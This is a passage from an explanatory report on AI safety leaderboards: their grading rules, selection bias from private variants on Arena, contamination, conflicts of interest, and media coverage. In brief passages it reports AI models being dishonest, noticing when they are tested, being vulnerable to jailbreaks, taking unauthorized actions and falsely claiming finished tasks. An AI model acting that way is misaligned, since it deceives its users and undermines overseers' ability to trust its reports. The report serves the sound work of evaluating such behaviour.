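OpenAI's score fell less than half as much as Google DeepMind's, but only OpenAI's grade dropped a step. The Future of Life Institute marks grade changes with arrows, and it gave OpenAI the same downward arrow as DeepSeek, whose score fell 18 times as far. OpenAI's earlier move up a step, from the C it received in July 2025, took a rise of 0.21 from a score of 2.10.

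A change of 0.03 may not reflect any change at OpenAI. Between December and July, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added two indicators. If seven reviewers graded all six domains, OpenAI would have kept its overall C+ if three or four of their 42 grades for it had been one step higher, such as a B- instead of a C+. Fortune (2025) reported the December results as letters, and readers who compare those with July's letters will see that OpenAI fell, but they won't see how small the drop was.

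The rounding rule has a larger effect than any of this. Rounding to the nearest letter value would raise six of the nine July grades without changing any reviewer's opinion. Anthropic would have a B- instead of a C+, and one company would fail instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but they give quite different impressions of the industry. The F band is also more than twice as wide as most of the others, because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI and Mistral therefore get the same grade, although their scores are further apart than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

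The institute prints the score under the letter, which helps as long as readers look at it. It could also print the distance to the nearest boundary, for example "C, 0.02 below C+". Alternatively, it could change a company's letter only when the score crosses a boundary by some minimum amount. With a minimum of 0.05, OpenAI would have kept its C+. But Meta would have stayed at D despite its much larger improvement, because its new score is only 0.02 above the boundary for a D+. Companies with the same score could also have different letters, depending on their previous letters. Printing the distance is simpler and has neither problem.

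### Grades that move with the other models

Other makers also have to choose where to set boundaries. RiskRubric, a rating system launched in 2025, turned a score from 0 to 100 into a grade from A to F (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The benchmark AILuminate uses words instead of letters and sets most of its boundaries by comparison with other models.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, developed AILuminate to test how chat models respond to requests involving 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, a model's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's rules. The grade depends mainly on the ratio

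$$S^* = \frac{\text{model's violation rate}}{\text{reference system's violation rate}}$$

To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring systems among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size. It then uses the higher of their two violation rates. The last column below shows the resulting bands if that rate is 2%:

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is 2% |
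|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of 0.5 or less | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more | 6% or more |

Excellent is the only absolute grade. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned it in version 1.0 or in the safety results of a later test of resistance to attacks.

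The other four grades depend on the reference system, so a model can drop a grade without changing. If the reference rate improved from 2% to 1%, a model with a rate of 0.8% would drop from Very Good to Good, and one with 1.6% would drop from Good to Fair. MLCommons wants this because it raises expectations as the technology improves. But a grade is then meaningful only with its date. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a model's overall grade to include the benchmark's version and the date they retrieved the result.

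The word "Good" sounds like an absolute judgment of a model's safety, but a relative grade only compares the model with a reference system. If the reference system violated the rules 20% of the time, a model that violated them 25% of the time would still be graded Good. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that good grades don't mean a system is free of risk. Yet *AILuminate* also says that the overall grade should help nontechnical users answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" A relative grade is better suited to a buyer who has already decided to use a chatbot and is choosing which one.

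The grades do have one clear advantage over ranks. The public table for version 1.0 rates four of its 15 systems Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. It lists systems alphabetically within each grade, so readers can't mistake a trivial difference between two Good systems for a meaningful one. The table also makes it easy to see the effect of safeguards, since Mistral Large received a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output.

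*AILuminate* acknowledges that the error band around a result can span several grades. The largest known source of error is the AI models that judge the responses. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they label many acceptable responses as violations. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which makes the grades more reliable than the raw percentages.

But the bias doesn't cancel completely. Judges that wrongly flag the same share of every model's acceptable responses push the grades toward the middle. Suppose the judges catch every violation and also wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses. A model with a true violation rate of 1% would then measure about 2.0%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% would measure about 3.0%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which lowers the model's grade from Very Good to Good. For a model with a true rate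 of 6%, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.3, which raises its grade from Poor to Fair.

### What a pass mark can show

A pass mark is most useful when a reader has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a government agency may buy a model. FAR.AI published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its leaderboard. A model that fails has a weakness that competing developers already know how to prevent, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that passing does not certify a model as secure.

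One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but failed attacks don't prove that it has none. This affects every pass mark for security, so a label such as "failed the minimum standard" is safer to print than "passed", which readers can easily take to mean "secure". Leaderboard makers could replace "passed" with "no failure found in these tests".

Chance also affects whether a model near the pass mark passes. Suppose a model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than five of 500 prompts, or 1%. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about a quarter of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.8% would fail about a fifth of the time.

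The makers can demand stronger evidence by allowing only one harmful answer in 500. A model with a true rate of 1% would then pass only about 4% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would pass only 29% of the time. This is the same conflict between false alarms and missed problems as with the funnel plots, and the only way to reduce both is to test more. With 5,000 prompts, a limit of about 37 harmful answers would reject nearly every model with a true rate of 1% and pass nearly every model with a true rate of 0.5%.

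A pass mark can also discourage further improvement, because scoring above it doesn't change a developer's result in the table. Printing the score next to "pass" or "fail" would restore some of the incentive to improve and show readers which models barely passed.

### Direction, color and order on the page

Whatever form the results take, readers have to know which end of the scale is good. Lower scores indicate safer models on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, but higher scores do on the Systemic Risk Index, although its name suggests the opposite. FAR.AI lists models from least to most secure. That order makes sense for a group that wants to draw attention to the weakest model, but someone used to ordinary league tables could assume the model at the top is the most secure.

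Hospital report cards have the same problem, since low death rates are good. Sander, Emmert and colleagues (2015), in *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, surveyed 2,027 people in Germany using displays from ten of the country's most visited hospital comparison websites. Each person saw three of the ten displays, with five hospitals in each, and tried to pick the best hospital. On average, 61% found the one with the lowest death rate after adjustment for patients' risk, and 7% picked the one with the highest. Success varied with the features of the display:

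| Feature of the display | Correct with the feature | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| States whether high or low values are better | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| Marks a range of good results | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Bar chart with traffic-light colors | 73.9% | 55.1% |
| Sorts hospitals by performance | 72.3% | 57.8% |
| Table without symbols | 46.2% | 64.5% |
| Has missing values | 49.6% | 68.3% |

The researchers compared real websites, which differ in many ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of any single feature. Only two websites sorted the hospitals by performance, and both also used traffic-light colors and stated the direction of the scale. A third website used the colors and stated the direction but did not sort the hospitals, and 77% of its users chose correctly, slightly more than on either sorted site. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that sorting helped.

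Leaderboard makers should state whether higher or lower scores are better, ideally in the column heading, where a screenshot will include it. This takes little effort, but it may not be enough. Sander and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often took the worst nursing homes for the best because their percentages were higher, despite a warning at the top of the page. In the German survey, every bar chart used longer bars for worse results, and one person explained a choice by pointing to "the longest blue bar in the diagram".

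A leaderboard can reverse its scale so that higher is always better, for example by reporting safe responses instead of failures, but this makes differences between good models look smaller. Safe-response rates of 97% and 99% seem almost equal, although the first model fails three times as often as the second. A table could show the safe-response rate first and add the failure rate as a count, such as "3 failures in 100".

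Traffic-light colors are a kind of grade, so they have the same boundary problems. They also don't help people compare options when nearly everything gets the same color. Of the 51 colored symbols on the German websites, 44 were green, and three sites showed green for all five hospitals. Colors helped less clearly in tables than in bar charts. Only 52% of people chose correctly with tables that had symbols, but the colors may not be the reason, because all three tables also had missing or incomplete information or lacked other helpful features.

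Sorting has a stronger effect on choices than on understanding. In the study of college applications, Luca and Smith found that rankings had no effect when the colleges appeared in alphabetical order, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of how to calculate the ranks. Leaderboard makers can use this to weaken the effect of a ranking they don't trust. If the data don't show a clear difference between the top six models, listing those six alphabetically will probably mislead fewer readers than numbering them. But alphabetical order makes readers work harder when the differences are real. Sander and colleagues list several studies in which sorting by performance helped people find the best provider, and one in which alphabetical order worked better.

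Missing values can hurt an entry's reputation even when its known results are good. On one of the German websites, the hospital with the lowest death rate didn't report how many cases it had treated, and one respondent called it "suspect" for that reason. Such distrust is reasonable when a company has refused to disclose something, but not when the leaderboard's makers haven't run a test. The leaderboard should therefore state why a value is missing, such as "not yet tested" or "company declined".

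As with Arena's ratings, a shortened axis can exaggerate a small gap. If two models have safe-response rates of 97% and 99%, starting the axis at 96% makes the second bar three times as long as the first. A chart of failure rates would show the same threefold difference with bars that start at zero, but the less safe model would have the longer bar. The survey didn't test different axis ranges, although two websites drew their bars too narrow for readers to compare, which left only the printed numbers.

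## Deciding who may enter, retest and withdraw

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked a Meta model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was a different version from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customized "to optimize for human preference". The rating may have been accurate, but the public couldn't use the model it described.

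Every leaderboard needs rules about which models may enter, how many versions a developer may try first, and when a model leaves. Few readers see these rules, even though the rules can change what a score means as much as the choice of tests can.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Arena handled entry, retesting and withdrawal between January 2024 and April 2025. The study combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for comparisons of two answers) and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its commercial rivals.

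Arena's public records leave out private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that a developer tests without a public score. To find them, the researchers ran a script that entered 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

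These counts are approximate, because a model can name the wrong company when someone asks who made it. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a major release, so developers with quieter schedules in that period may have tested more variants at other times. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began earlier. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on November 20 and regained it with another model a day later, which would be hard without several candidates ready.

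### What picking the best of several does to a score

Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good variants, each with a true rating of $\mu$. Their measured ratings are independent and normally distributed around $\mu$ with standard error $\sigma$. The developer releases the variant with the highest measured rating, and the leaderboard publishes that same rating.

For a single variant, the error is as likely to be negative as positive. For the best of 27, it is almost certain to be positive. The chance that all 27 errors fall below $z$ standard errors is $\Phi(z)^{27}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one of them does. This reaches 50% when $\Phi(z)$ is 0.975, at a $z$ of about 1.95. The winner's error therefore exceeds 1.95 standard errors half the time. Its average is

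$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For 27 variants, $e_N$ is 2.0, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of $\mu + 2\sigma$ for a model whose true rating is $\mu$. A 95% confidence interval around that rating would miss the true value about half the time instead of one time in 20.

If a model on Arena faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 347 points divided by the square root of its number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

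| Equally good variants | Expected excess in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

(Singh and colleagues replace $e_N$ with an upper limit on it, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives 2.57 for 27 variants.) An excess of 13 points changes the predicted chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points, but it is half the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

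Real variants usually differ, because developers change the training data or settings between them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the winner's expected lead over the average variant has two parts:

$$\underbrace{e_N\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{e_N\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

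With 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and a $\tau$ of 20 points, the winner's measured rating is about 42 points above average, of which about 38 are real and 4 are luck. Larger differences between variants therefore increase the benefit of private testing but reduce the error in the published rating.

Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias and note that part of it remains however many votes Arena collects. That part reflects a real difference in how much voters like the variants, but it can still make a comparison unfair. In one of their simulations, a developer with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants and the rival submitted only one. Voters' approval also doesn't measure safety, so a developer that picks the most popular of 27 variants could pick one that refuses too little.

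The researchers also tested the effect on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. That is consistent with the argument, since a developer could publish the luckier copy. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, but the paper shows the extreme ends of the two models' scores, which makes a large gap more likely.

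The same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks. Suppose 27 variants each have a true failure rate of 12% and face 500 prompts. If their measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 9%. Variants that face the same prompts tend to have correlated errors, which weakens the effect. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, making the lowest measured rate about 10.5%. A cap on official entries would not prevent this, because developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like.

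### Access to data and removals from the table

Developers also learn from the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that models with closed weights received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. The rest went to 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licenses (29.7%) and 41 fully open-source models (8.9%). On its busiest day in the sample, one Google model took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small company. Developers that host a model themselves see every prompt sent to it, while those that rely on another host could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

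These prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. An OpenAI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on the MMLU exam questions did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so training on Arena data had made the copies better at Arena's kind of prompt but not more knowledgeable.

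Arena also decides when to stop showing a model. By spring 2025, according to the same study, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

A model that leaves keeps a rating based on old votes, while the questions change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% of the total in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a retired model that is good at Russian may now be rated too low. Removing a model can also affect how the others rank. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with the typical task changing halfway through. When they removed one model at that point, the final order was completely different. In another simulation, with seven models, letting only certain pairs meet put four of them in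 the wrong order. Both simulations show that removals can distort this type of ranking, but the researchers chose the conditions, so the results don't show how much Arena's own ranking was distorted.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena disputed most of these criticisms. It replied that any developer may test as many private variants as Arena's systems can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The passage that Willison (2024) quoted from those rules lets developers test unreleased models anonymously but doesn't mention trying several and releasing the best. Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants.

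The two sides differ most about the size of the benefit. Arena objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Its estimate is close to the 14 points for 50 equally good variants in the table above. The revised paper's main simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a spread of about 27 points, though a summary box still gives the older figure of 100 points for ten variants. Nobody outside the companies knows the real spread. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

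Arena replied that the two identical copies' scores don't differ substantially, because their confidence intervals overlap. It put the share of open models at 40.9% instead of 8.8%, mainly by counting open-weight models. The revised paper's figures for fully open and open-weight models add up to a similar 38.6%. Arena defended showing the best models more often as better for visitors. It also rejected the training experiment as evidence about Arena, since Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and an AI judge. This objection is fair regarding the size of the gain, because nobody tested the three copies on Arena's voters.

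Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed with this answer, because a developer could still submit dozens of models and have only the best score published. Singh and colleagues added margins of error to the revised paper and repeated its main findings in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

Arena has since adopted some of their recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

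| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score, with no retraction | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated cap |
| Remove closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose the pairs of models that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
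| List every model removed | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena now marks a tested model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes" from after the release, but it doesn't state how many are enough. Its reply in 2025 mentioned 2,000. If the developer chose the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, and Arena pools old and new votes, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the resulting inflation in the score only from 13 points to about 8. Bringing it below one point would take about 35,000 fresh votes, whereas dropping the old votes would remove it immediately.

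Arena also still doesn't disclose how many variants are behind each score. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, but readers can't match those tests to the entries in the table. Arena still shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, so those who test more variants can learn more about its visitors.

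### Which version, with which settings

Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score at launch, before its model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. These rules address the problem with Llama 4, at least for differences that Arena detects.

A model's name alone doesn't determine how it was run, however. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a developer choose the system prompt for its public model. The October version omits the sentence allowing this. Many models also have adjustable reasoning levels. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added GPT-6 Astra at "max" and Claude Opus 5.5 at "medium" to its web search ranking on the same day in October 2026. Arena includes the setting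 in the name, so a careful reader can see that the two entries differ in reasoning level as well as developer.

The changelog also reports that in July 2026 Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onward. It gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether the model, its settings or something else had changed.

For a safety table, the largest difference is often between a model and the product built on it. A chatbot can have filters, age checks and hidden instructions that the bare model lacks. Mistral Large's grade in AILuminate rose from Fair to Good with a filter, so the grade that applies to a user depends on whether their version has the filter. Arena tests AI agents in its own Agent Mode, with its own tools, and assigns models to sessions at random. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a company whose staff use OpenAI's Codex or another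 developer's agent may see different behavior.

### Whether developers can see the test

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found a gain from training on prompts similar to the test items, and training on the items themselves could have a larger effect. Publishing test items lets outsiders check them but also lets developers train on them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, introduces a leaderboard of 24 models and releases the 904 scenarios it uses to test behaviors such as honesty under pressure. A critic can read a scenario and object to it, but a later model may do well partly because its developer trained it on the scenarios.

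When test items are secret, readers have to trust that the items are sound and that no developer has seen them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, who hide some or all of the evaluation process, and cites Arena and Scale AI as examples. Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers, so a customer might receive data that resembles the test even if nobody intends to leak it.

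Leaderboard makers can publish a random half of the test items and keep the other half secret. If a model fails 3% of the public items and 9% of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public half. Makers who test through a developer's own servers should assume that the developer can read every item after the first run, so they should replace the secret half regularly.

### How missing evidence counts

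Because only five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, reviewers had to judge the other four on public evidence. A company that answers can describe good practices it has never published, so part of the gap between companies' scores may reflect their willingness to answer the survey.

Suppose a table averages ten indicators on the institute's scale of 0 to 4.3, and a company has evidence for six of them, which average 2.5. Ignoring the four gaps gives a score of 2.5, counting them as zero gives 1.5, and assuming the best possible practice gives 3.2. The evidence is consistent with any score from 1.5 to 3.2.

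Leaving unanswered questions out of a score rewards a company for hiding its worst practices. Counting them as zero gives companies a reason to disclose, but it treats a missing answer as proof of danger. A table could print a score of 2.5 with a range of 1.5 to 3.2, so that readers could decide how much to trust a company that doesn't answer.

The way a score is defined can also create missing data. Until October 12, 2026, one part of Arena's agent ranking measured how many turns a model needed to recover after a failed command. A session without failures produced no result, so models got no credit for avoiding them. Arena now counts failures per command. It reported that many models shifted as a result, although the models themselves had not changed.

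### Who runs the table and who pays

Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion from investors including Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and Salesforce Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

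Along with the funding, Arena announced its own safety leaderboard, the Alignment Index. It measures how often AI agents in real sessions take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Arena's argument that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. Arena said it was taking on that role. In the first ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, and Claude Fable was ninth.

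There is no evidence that payments have affected any of these positions. But a company that depends on developers for revenue has a reason to avoid rules they dislike, such as having to publish every private score. Arena has released its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't tell how many variants a customer tried because the public data omit private battles.

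A security company that ranks models and also sells safeguards has a different conflict of interest. It gains customers when unprotected models look dangerous, and it could choose attacks that its own filter stops. Its results may still be correct, since it specializes in finding weaknesses. Readers should give more weight to an attack that outsiders can repeat than to a ranking in which models improve after adding the company's product. If the company tests its own filter, it should test competing filters against the same attacks.

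Nonprofits can have interests too, such as the policy goals behind the AI Safety Index's indicator on banning superintelligence. These interests matter less when a nonprofit publishes its indicators, because readers can see any they disagree with.

The choice of an AI judge can create a conflict of interest even if the leaderboard's makers have none. *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a leaderboard covering 37 behaviors, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge, and a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The leaderboard's makers publish a measurement of the judge's bias. Makers can also have judges from several developers score the same answers and show how the ranking changes with each judge.

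### Disclosures that let readers correct a score

Many of these effects would do less harm if the makers published a few facts beside each entry:

| Disclosure | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|
| Number of private variants, with all their scores | Estimate how much of the published score is luck |
| Share of votes or tests from after the developer chose the model | Reduce that estimate in proportion |
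| Exact version, reasoning level, system prompt and filters | Check that the tested model matches the one in use |
| Who could see the items, and since when | Discount the scores of models trained after that date |
| Which results are missing, why, and how they count | Recalculate the score under a different rule |
| When and why a model stopped taking part | Recognize ratings that rest on old tests |
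| Payments from ranked companies, investors and products for sale | Decide which results need an outside check |

Suppose a model has a rating of 1,520, and its developer tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. If the variants' measured ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, luck probably contributed about 2.0 × 6.3² / 21, or 4 points, so the corrected rating is 1,516. If Arena had since added 3,000 new votes to the original ones, the correction would be only 2 points. A reader who knew the number of variants but not their scores could still calculate that luck should be expected to add at most 13 points, the figure if all the variants were equally good.

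Leaderboard makers can spare readers this calculation by retesting the released product, on new items or with new votes, and publishing only that result. The second test costs money, but it keeps luck in the first test from affecting the published score, even if the developer never reveals how many variants it tried.

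## How developers, journalists and policymakers use the rankings

Software teams, AI companies, reporters and officials use safety leaderboards for different purposes. Most of the evidence about this comes from small interview studies, one survey, news reports and statements by people with a stake in the rankings. None of these sources compares decisions made with and without a safety leaderboard, so they are better evidence of what readers notice than of how rankings affect what they do.

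### Choosing a model

Developers who build products on existing models seem to use scores mainly to rule models out. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. A poor score was more likely to disqualify a model than a good score was to qualify it. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

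This caution makes sense when a test misses many faults but rarely reports false ones. Suppose a company considers 200 models, half of them unsuitable, and a benchmark gives low scores to 60 of the unsuitable models and 10 of the suitable ones. Then 60 of the 70 models with low scores are unsuitable (86%), but only 90 of the 130 with high scores are suitable (69%). Safety benchmarks are probably like this, because they cover only some of the ways a model can do harm.

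Several participants doubted that they could judge from public scores whether a model was safe enough. One, who built tests of safety features for a company, couldn't rely on public benchmarks because the company had its own policy on what counted as safe. A policy researcher thought it was feasible to compare models but much harder to measure a model's actual risk, because people use models in ways that benchmarks don't reproduce. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to tell which of two people is healthier. If that is right, a developer may learn more from a change in one model's score than from the model's rank.

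Hardy and colleagues held the interviews in September 2024, two months before the first AI Safety Index. They asked about benchmarks of all kinds, so their findings apply to safety leaderboards only by inference.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of them doctoral students, about general leaderboards such as Arena. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One participant treated a ranking as "a prior" that narrowed the search for a model. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one attributed 90% of their usage to such recommendations.

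The paper has better evidence that peers influence people than for the paradox in its title, that people use rankings they distrust. Its tally lists six participants as skeptical, not eight, and only three as using rankings as a filter. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and people who have never checked a ranking can't be using it despite their distrust. The interviewer also showed everyone a brief overview of leaderboard types, so some participants may have formed their opinions during the interview.

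If developers mostly follow their peers, many may hear about a safety leaderboard second-hand, for example from a teammate who read the table and tells them which model came first. The teammate is unlikely to mention rank intervals or notes on missing results, which is a reason to put the most important limitation on the same line as the score.

All eight participating researchers preferred rankings based on votes to rankings based on fixed benchmarks, although five mentioned that votes could be manipulated. Some found votes easier to understand, and one didn't know what a score of 68% or 72% on the MMLU exam questions meant. Their preference for votes is awkward for safety leaderboards because votes are weak evidence that a model is safe. Reporting failures as counts would make benchmarks somewhat easier to understand.

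Five of the eight participants also wanted separate scores for different tasks, which fits with how the ten practitioners in the study by Jung and colleagues used the adjustable ranking. Some of the eight also asked for confidence intervals.

### Building a model

Companies that build models have more reason than anyone to watch the scores. One product researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that when a model's result gets worse during development, coworkers look for the cause, undo changes and sometimes "try to slip in another checkpoint before things get released". A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

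Switching checkpoints may replace a faulty version with a better one. But if the team tries several on the same test and keeps the one that scores highest, part of the improvement will be luck, as with the private variants on Arena. Meta's 27 variants are the clearest case of a developer preparing for a public leaderboard, though that leaderboard measured preference rather than safety. The interview shows that scores can affect which version a company releases, but not how often safety scores do.

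Leaderboard makers can also give developers something to advertise. In a newsletter for readers without a technical background, the Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model. The same issue reported that Anthropic's own audit had found the model somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks, and that it tended to be dishonest and to notice when it was being tested. An advertisement could quote the praise accurately and leave out the audit's findings. MLCommons already requires anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to include the version and date. A similar rule could require them to include the main limitation.

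The Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its July 2026 list has 30 recommendations for the nine companies. Some mainly involve writing a document, such as the safety framework and whistleblower policy that it urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each to publish. Others would require more of a company, such as its request that Anthropic restore an earlier commitment to pause development.

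A company that publishes a policy to improve its grade may still make its staff safer, since employees can cite the policy and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But a grade based only on the document would miss bad practice at the company. The institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but criticized the company for undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

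### What general readers say they understand

The survey by Emmerson and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how people read a safety leaderboard. The 21 volunteers who explored the Systemic Risk Index were more confident about what its score means than about its limits. The table shows six of the 13 statements they rated, with the average rating on the five-point scale:

| Statement, in short | Rated 4 or 5 | Average |
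|---|---|---|
| It is clear whether higher scores are better | 20 | 4.62 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 | 4.33 |
| I can easily find the sources, method and limitations | 15 | 3.76 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organization is safe | 12 | 3.67 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 | 3.62 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 | 3.24 |

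The same 21 people rated every statement. Twenty agreed that they understood the score, and 11 did not agree that they understood its limits. These groups add up to 31, so at least ten people belong to both. At most one person could have agreed that they understood the limits but not the score. If the two patterns were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

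The gap is therefore probably real, at least among these volunteers, but its meaning is less certain because the survey recorded only what they believed about their own understanding. Agreeing with any of the 13 statements reflects well on the dashboard, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised all the ratings, though that wouldn't explain the difference between statements. But the statement about limits is harder to agree with honestly, because no one can list everything a score leaves out.

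A better study would recruit a more representative group and ask questions with right answers, such as whether Anthropic's score of 73.5 shows that its chatbot is safe for children. It could then show half the participants a version of the page with the limitations beside the score.

One result is reassuring. Nearly everyone said that the direction of the scale was clear, despite the index's misleading name.

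### What news reports pass on

Many people encounter a ranking only through the news. The next table compares five reports on the July 2026 AI Safety Index, found through English-language news and web searches in early December 2026. They are the reports from Axios, AFP and Krishan, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The selection excludes content farms but is otherwise a convenience sample, so it can show which mistakes and omissions occur but not how common they are.

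| Report | Grades or scores | Ranks | Method | Names companies that didn't answer the survey | Limits or objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Letters for six companies | First, fourth and seventh | Seven reviewers, 37 indicators, survey | Yes | The institute's views on AI risk, Mistral's objection |
| AFP | Letter for Anthropic | Seven companies, two wrong | Seven experts, six categories | Yes | Mistral's objection |
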